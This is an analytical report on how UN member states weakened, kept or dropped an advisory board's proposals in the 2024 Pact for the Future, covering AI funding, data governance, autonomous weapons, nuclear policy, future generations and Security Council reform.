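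The brief is closer to the Board's concerns than the Compact is. The Board wanted the Summit to adopt a definition of collective security that included dangers from AI. In the Compact, states wrote about AI's risks mainly in terms of sustainable development, well-being and human rights. Two years later, the Panel they had created suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security. It based this on its study of an incident that happened long after the Board finished its work.

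### The fund changed its purpose

The Board proposed a fund for research and preparedness on existential risks. In the Compact, states instead asked the Secretary-General to develop voluntary ways to finance AI capacity-building, taking into account the AI Advisory Body's recommendations on a Global Fund on AI.

Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the skills and resources to use and govern AI themselves. In the Compact, it includes training programmes, affordable computing power, representative data and access to open AI models. States hoped for more investment in it, particularly from private companies and philanthropists. Such spending could help a developing country regulate AI safely, but it could equally pay for a crop-forecasting system or a university course. None of the money is reserved for research on catastrophic risks.

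The Pact's opening, in the UN General Assembly draft of 20 September 2024, refers to "catastrophic and existential risks", but only as dangers in general. States did not connect the phrase to AI or to a research budget. The Board's fund therefore counts as dropped, although the Compact contains a similar-sounding provision.

That provision also shows how closely the negotiators followed the AI Advisory Body. The draft that mentions the Body's recommendations on a fund is dated one day after the Body published its final report, so the drafters either knew of them in advance or added the reference at the end of the talks. They credited the AI Advisory Body by name in the Compact's AI provisions, which do not mention the Board.

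### The digital commission and the data compact

States created neither the Global Commission on Just and Sustainable Digitalization nor the task force that was to design it. They relied instead on forums that grew out of the UN's World Summit on the Information Society in 2003 and 2005. They recognised one of these, the Internet Governance Forum, which the Commission might have absorbed, as the primary place for governments, companies and civil society to discuss internet governance.

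Any new central body was likely to meet suspicion. In July 2024, while states were still negotiating the Compact, internet pioneers including Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee warned in an open letter that some proposals for it could be read as requiring more centralised internet governance. The Board's Commission might have eased part of this concern by giving companies and civil society seats, but it would also have concentrated agenda-setting in one UN body. States affirmed in the adopted Compact that internet governance must remain "global and multi-stakeholder in nature".

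They did ask the Secretary-General to propose an office to coordinate digital work across the UN, building on the office of his technology envoy. This would address the Board's complaint that nobody coordinated the UN's many digital activities. It would not replace the Commission, which would have let outsiders help set the agenda.

The Board had also asked states to consider letting bodies such as the International Criminal Court and the International Court of Justice act on digital threats to peace, including state-sponsored disinformation and attacks on infrastructure. States promised in the Compact to work together against disinformation, but they gave the courts no new role.

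On data, states took up more of what the Board proposed. The Board had wanted a core group to draft a Global Data Compact. States instead asked the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development to set up a working group on data governance. The working group's recommendations may include "fundamental principles of data governance", ways to make national and regional data systems compatible, and options for sharing the benefits of data and moving it safely across borders.

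Those subjects overlap heavily with the Board's, but the outcome is much less certain. The group may propose principles but does not have to, and states set no date for adopting them. States agreed only to continue discussions toward "common understandings". They encouraged the group to report by the Assembly's eighty-first session, which runs until September 2027, so in December 2026 it still had time.

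States accepted 2030 as a deadline for the more technical work. By then they aim to develop common definitions and standards for reusing data for public benefit, and to have 50% more data available for monitoring the Sustainable Development Goals. They did not set that deadline for a global agreement on principles, and they did not launch the Decade for Data that the Board had wanted to lead up to such an agreement.

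The Board's proposed data hub for crises also disappeared. It would have connected public and private organisations that agreed in advance to share particular data in an emergency, with safeguards already in place. The Board saw these agreements as the way to make data available quickly. The Compact contains nothing like them, though states promised to develop open data systems for disaster warning and response.

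### Autonomous weapons: a deadline lost and partly recovered

On lethal autonomous weapons, states left out both the Board's deadline and the transfer to the General Assembly that was to follow it. In Action 27 of the Pact, they agreed to "advance with urgency" discussions in the expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, aimed at developing an instrument "without prejudging its nature". This phrase leaves open whether the result will be a binding treaty or a voluntary declaration, which let governments that disagreed on the question accept the same text.

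Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty on these weapons, welcomed the reference to urgency but said the passage was significantly weaker than in earlier drafts because a few states had pushed back. The proposal counts as weakened rather than dropped, since states did aim for an instrument. But Guterres had already called for limits on autonomous weapons in 2021, and the Pact omits the transfer to the Assembly, the part of the proposal that was distinctive to the Board. Nothing in Action 27 therefore indicates that its drafters relied on the Board.

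The Assembly has since voted on the issue without taking over the talks. It adopted the UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) on 2 December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for another resolution, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

The Convention's members still made the important decisions in Geneva, where they work by consensus. In October 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol (a treaty attached to the Convention) in 2027. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the relevant committee, then suggested a slower schedule of 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028.

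On 21 November, after a week-long conference, states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Guterres had hoped for a legally binding agreement in 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could view it positively or negatively. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

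The talks now have a deadline, which is part of what the Board wanted, but missing it has no consequence. A government that prefers no rules therefore loses little by waiting until 2028. The Board's proposal to move the talks to the General Assembly would have changed this, because the Assembly can act by majority and most states already support controls. Russia and the United States could not have stopped other states from writing a treaty, though they could still have refused to join it.

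### Human control of nuclear launches

The Board had asked states only to consider banning nuclear launches outside human control, but the Pact does not include even that request. In Action 25, states recommitted to eliminating nuclear weapons and promised to take all possible steps to prevent nuclear war, but they did not address who or what may order a launch. In Action 27, they agreed to keep assessing the risks and opportunities of military AI, but did not mention nuclear weapons. The Scientific Panel cannot address this issue because its mandate excludes military uses of AI.

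The idea made more progress outside the UN. In November 2024, two months after the Summit, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covered only two of the nine nuclear-armed states and created no ban.

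## What became of the proposals on future generations, voting and security

States kept two of the Board's twelve main proposals on future generations, voting and security, weakened six and dropped four. They devoted an annex of the Pact to future generations, but left out majority voting, a conference to review the UN Charter and a date for abolishing nuclear weapons.

| What the Board proposed | What states adopted in September 2024 | Grade |
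|---|---|---|
| Recognition of the rights of future generations | A promise to safeguard their "needs and interests" | Weakened |
| Long-term analysis and impact assessments | Commitments to both, and to coordination across government | Kept |
| A system to hold everyone to their commitments | A report and a review meeting | Weakened |
| An Envoy with a broad mandate and resources | A neutral mention of the Secretary-General's proposal | Weakened |
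| Majority voting, or a new meaning of consensus | Nothing | Dropped |
| A Charter review conference | More talks in the existing forum | Dropped |
| A Security Council with more seats for underrepresented regions | The same principle, with no number of seats | Kept |
| Tighter limits on the veto | Further discussion of the veto | Weakened |
| Immediate action by the General Assembly when the Council fails | A general call to enhance the Assembly's role | Weakened |
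| New powers for the Peacebuilding Commission, which might become a Council | A promise to strengthen the Commission | Weakened |
| A promise by all nuclear-armed states of no first use | Respect for existing assurances | Dropped |
| A date for abolishing nuclear weapons, perhaps 2045 | The goal of abolition, with no date | Dropped |

### Rights, or needs and interests

The Board wanted recognition of the rights of future generations to be a "centrepiece" of the Summit's outcome. In the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), states promised instead to safeguard those generations' "needs and interests". The difference matters legally because a right gives somebody a duty to respect it, and a government that infringes it may have to justify itself in court. A government should take interests into account, but it can weigh the interests of people living in 2100 against cheaper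 energy today, choose the cheaper energy, and still say that it kept its promise.

The Declaration is not binding, so nobody could have sued under it even if it had recognised rights. But lawyers cite such texts as evidence of what states accept as law, and some believe the law already protects future generations. Basson, Liebenberg and Wewerinke-Singh (2025) write that the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, a text by legal experts, affirm obligations that already bind states. That argument would have been stronger if the UN's members had recognised such rights, but the phrase they chose does little to support it.

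Recognition would also have raised practical problems. People who do not exist cannot complain that a government has violated their rights, so somebody would have to act for them. It was also unclear who belonged to the group. Juliana Almeida, an environmental law specialist at the UN Environment Programme, said in Eco-Business' *The United Nations wants to appoint a special envoy for future generations* that this was "still a big question". In the Declaration, states defined future generations as those that "do not yet exist", which excludes today's children. The commentary *Declaration on Future Generations, Rev. 1* (2024) describes this as the first international definition of the term.

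### How the wording changed

The co-facilitators, Brian Wallace of Jamaica and Yoka Brandt of the Netherlands, mentioned the rights of future generations three times in the United Nations' *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), in passages on prosperity and sustainable development, health, and partnerships with outside groups. They removed the word "rights" from the first and third passages in the *REV1 Declaration on Future Generations*. Future generations' right to health remained through the *REV2 Declaration on Future Generations*, but the *REV3 Declaration on Future Generations* includes a right to health without attributing it to them in particular.

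| Draft | Prosperity and development | Health | Special Envoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 26 March | "Rights" of future generations | "Rights" of future generations | "Encourage" the Secretary-General to appoint one |
| First revision, 31 May | Their "ability" | The "same right" as others | "Encourage" |
| Second revision, 2 July | Their "opportunity" | Their "right" | "Request" |
| Third revision, 13 August | Their "opportunity" | A general right | "Take note" of his proposal |
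| Adopted text, 22 September | Their "opportunity" | A general right | "Take note" |

The rights wording in the zero draft is the closest the Declaration came to the Board's distinctive request. It could have come from the Board's report, but any of the governments that contributed to the draft could also have asked for rights. According to the SDG Knowledge Hub's *Declaration on Future Generations Zero Draft Process Roadmap Available* (2024), Wallace and Brandt based the draft on what governments had sent them in February.

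The wording that survived can be traced more clearly, to the United Nations Secretary-General's policy brief on future generations. The brief suggested how states could meet today's demands "in a way that safeguards the interests of future generations", and nearly the same words appear in every draft of the Declaration and in the adopted text. The brief is dated March 2023, the month before the Board published its report, so the published report cannot have been the brief's source. The Board had also used the phrase "needs and interests" to describe what the Secretary-General wanted in *Our Common Agenda*, before asking for rights as a further step. States adopted the Secretary-General's position and declined to add rights.

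### Who objected

The public record does not show which governments got the rights removed or the Envoy clause weakened. The SDG Knowledge Hub reported that the co-facilitators explained one round of changes by saying they had looked first for "areas of clear consensus". A few determined objections might therefore have been enough to cause either change.

*Broken Silence* (Surasky, 2024) reported that in August the United Kingdom, the United States, Russia and several members of the Group of 77 and China broke silence on the third revision within three days. The paper also wrongly names the United Kingdom, instead of the Netherlands, as a co-facilitator, so its inclusion of the United Kingdom among the objectors needs some caution.

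Governments objected to eleven of the thirteen commitments in that draft. Surasky attributes the disputes mostly to old quarrels. Developing countries wanted a reference to common but differentiated responsibilities, which remained an obstacle to agreement. A pledge to remedy "past tragedies" raised the question of reparations for colonial rule. Governments also disagreed over migration, the role of families, the right to development and the return of cultural property. They disputed a paragraph on health because of universal health coverage and its possible effect on drug patents.

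Surasky's list of disputed paragraphs includes neither the Envoy clause nor the passage on the opportunity of future generations to thrive. The co-facilitators had already weakened both by August. The hardest bargaining at the end was therefore about the claims of people alive now, although the text was meant for future generations. This helps to explain how "every sentence was contested for months", as the Stimson Center's *Who Could Be the Special Envoy for Future Generations?* (2024) puts it.

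### What governments promised to do

States accepted more of the Board's advice on planning. They promised to use science, data and strategic foresight (studying several possible futures to prepare for them). They also agreed to promote evidence-based impact assessments, analyse risks earlier, and encourage measures of progress that go beyond GDP. Their "whole-of-government approach" would have ministries and local authorities work together on policies that affect future generations.

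This is close to the second of the Board's three steps, which called for long-term analysis, goal-setting and impact assessments. But in his brief Guterres had also proposed better use of foresight, science and data, so the resemblance is weak evidence of the Board's influence. States set no deadlines for the promises and did not require any government to create an office or assess a particular kind of law. Surasky complained that most of the commitments were not specific to future generations and would benefit present ones just as much.

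The Board's third step was a system to hold all actors accountable. The zero draft listed several options, including an annual forum or high-level meeting with a review every few years. States settled on one high-level meeting of the General Assembly during its eighty-third session, which starts in September 2028. They asked the Secretary-General to report to that meeting on how far governments and the UN have carried out the Declaration. A government that has done nothing could be embarrassed at the meeting but would face no other sanction.

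### The Special Envoy

The Board took the idea of an Envoy from *Our Common Agenda*, so the Declaration's clause on the post is not evidence of the Board's influence. The Declaration mentions neither the resources nor the broad mandate that the Board had added. It describes an Envoy who would "support the implementation of this Declaration", a much narrower job.

The change from "request" to "take note" also meant that the Assembly did not put its authority behind the post, since "take note" expresses neither approval nor disapproval in UN documents. Guterres was left to pursue his own proposal and find the money for it.

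In October 2024, Guy Ryder, the UN's head of policy, told a conference in Hamburg that Guterres intended to appoint the Envoy for Future Generations "in the coming weeks", according to *Future Generations in Global Governance* (Tilbury, 2026). No appointment followed. In June 2025, the member states' budget committee declined to fund the post, and the proposed budget for 2026 left it out.

The UN was by then short of money and in the middle of UN80, a programme of cost-cutting and reform that Guterres had launched that year. He proposed ways to save on administration, review the tasks that states had given the UN, and reorganise its structure. The United Nations University's *How a Special Envoy for Future Generations Could Help Rescue UN80* explains that these proposals then went to governments for decisions. The UN's progress page, *Paragraph 32(a)*, lists the Envoy's terms of reference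 as completed but the appointment as "temporarily on hold", citing the organisation's finances and the reform.

Money may not be the whole explanation. More than 70 organisations signed an open letter calling for the appointment, and the School of International Futures' *Why a UN envoy for future generations cannot wait* says philanthropists are willing to pay for the post. The World Federalist Movement – Canada's *Ensuring UN Resilience through a Special Envoy for Future Generations* says governments that do not want strong oversight of their policies resist giving such an envoy much authority. It does not name these governments or say that they held up the appointment. They would have had more reason to resist the Envoy the Board had in mind than the one in the Declaration, who would mainly advise and advocate.

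The Assembly set up a working group, co-chaired by Jamaica and New Zealand, on how it creates and reviews UN mandates, and adopted a resolution on the subject on 31 March 2026. The post was nevertheless still on hold when Tilbury wrote in August. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026. Unless he makes the appointment before then, the decision will pass to his successor.

Less visible work has continued. The Secretary-General's office was due to bring together staff responsible for future generations across the UN in early 2026. Jamaica and the Netherlands have formed a group of governments to press for implementation. The European Commission went further in March 2026 by adopting a strategy on fairness between generations as its contribution to the Pact. Tilbury contrasts the Commission's speed with the UN's delay. But much of the strategy concerns housing, jobs and health care for people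 already alive, who fall outside the Declaration's definition of future generations.

### Majority voting

States did not take up majority voting or a new meaning of consensus. Neither appears in the 56 action titles of the UN General Assembly text or in the UN's own list of the Pact's achievements.

The silence procedure made this outcome likely, since any government, not only a great power, could use it to object to a sentence limiting its own power to block decisions. A small state that is often outvoted may see consensus as its main protection, and the Board was asking it to give this up before knowing which votes it would lose.

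The Assembly could have put the proposal to a vote, since its rules allow majority decisions. But it wanted the Pact to have everyone's support, which gives a non-binding text most of its weight. A vote would also have achieved little, because the Conference on Disarmament and the international lenders have their own members, and a majority in the Assembly cannot change their rules.

### The Security Council and peacebuilding

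Three of the Pact's actions concern the Security Council. States acknowledged an urgent need to make it more representative and pledged to "redress the historical injustice against Africa", which has no permanent seat, according to Africanews' *UN General Assembly approves blueprint to foster global unity* (2024). They also promised to address the under-representation of Asia-Pacific and Latin America. This matches the Board's principle that expansion should favour neglected regions, but African governments had also demanded this.

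The co-facilitators of the Pact had little say over the text on Security Council reform. Kuwait and Austria led separate negotiations on it, and the result was to enter the Pact "without change", according to the Global Policy Forum. The leaders of the existing talks therefore wrote the passage on how reform should proceed, and they had no obvious reason to hand the subject to a Charter review conference. In the text of 23 August (United Nations, 2024), states agreed to keep submitting "models", or detailed plans for a new Council, with a view to developing a consolidated model "in the future".

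Dialogue Initiatives' *Could the Pact for the Future Offer a Small Step Forward?* notes that the draft Pact did not settle whether to add permanent members to the Security Council or set formal limits on the veto, though it acknowledged the need to discuss the veto. The draft also included a call to "enhance" the General Assembly's role in peace and security. The Board had wanted a threat to go to the Assembly immediately if the Council failed to act.

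The talks resumed on 19 November 2024. By June 2025, governments had held six formal meetings and two informal ones, and the United Nations (2025) paper on the session credited the Pact with "renewed momentum". But the United Nations (2025) draft decision that carried the talks into the next session repeated the Pact's wording about a consolidated model "in the future". Ten months after the Summit, states had more plans to discuss but had not agreed on one. The Pact is due for review in 2028, but states have set no date as firm for finishing the reform.

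In Action 44 of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future*, states promised to strengthen the Peacebuilding Commission but did not turn it into a Council. Action 18 falls far short of the Board's idea of a body that could investigate and decide, since it has the Commission help states prevent conflict "upon their request" and with full respect for national ownership. States did accept a version of the Board's proposal for closer ties with international lenders, agreeing to pursue "stronger alignment" between those institutions, the UN and the needs of countries affected by conflict.

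### Nuclear weapons

In Action 25, states recommitted to the total elimination of nuclear weapons. They promised to respect existing security assurances, such as those given to members of nuclear-weapon-free zones, and to work faster on the disarmament obligations they already had. They did not pledge no first use of nuclear weapons or set a date for abolishing them.

Diplomats cited in *World Leaders Adopt UN ‘Pact for the Future’* (Kuramitsu, 2024) said the wording came out of intensive talks between the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers and the New Agenda Coalition, which campaigns for disarmament. The coalition's members are Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. Any of the five nuclear powers could have blocked a promise of no first use.

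The August draft of the Declaration included a pledge to seek "a safer world without nuclear weapons". Governments disputed the paragraph, and in the adopted version they promise only to promote peace and resolve conflicts peacefully.

### Finance and the climate

The results on finance and climate were similar. The Board had proposed a platform for dealing with the debts of governments that cannot repay them. States weakened this to a review of how the world handles such debts, postponing any decision on a new mechanism. On climate, the Board wanted a separate pact with measurable environmental targets and a way to hold governments and companies to them. States dropped the pact and committed to "accelerate meeting our obligations" under the existing climate treaties.

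### Judgements of the Pact

The UN's *About the Pact* describes the Pact as the most wide-ranging international agreement in decades. It calls the passage on the Security Council the most "progressive and concrete" commitment to reform since the 1960s, when states last enlarged the Council. Guterres called the nuclear section the first agreed multilateral support for disarmament in more than a decade. Mexico's foreign minister, Alicia Bárcena, said the Pact was more than "just another United Nations document".

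Others saw mostly old promises in the Pact. The Irish Times' *UN summit to adopt consensus pact for the future* (2024) said some of the actions read "more like aspirations than proposals" and noted that the Pact contains no specific plan for changing the Security Council. Kuramitsu wrote that the disarmament section renewed long-standing commitments.

These views conflict less than they seem to. States had agreed on so little about the Security Council and nuclear weapons for so long that jointly repeating an old commitment could count as the best result in years. Doing so had some diplomatic value when relations between the nuclear powers were poor. But earlier failures are a low standard for comparison, and the Board had asked for changes that would bind governments more tightly.

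The Pact's practical value depends on what governments do with it. In *Turning the Pact for the Future into SDG Action*, Snyder and Yusuf warn that political support and money for international organisations are "fast declining". The UN counts 363 commitments in the Pact and its annexes, and member states are responsible for 261 of them. UN80 most directly threatens the rest, as the Envoy's case shows. Governments can start assessing how their laws will affect future generations without waiting for the UN's budget.
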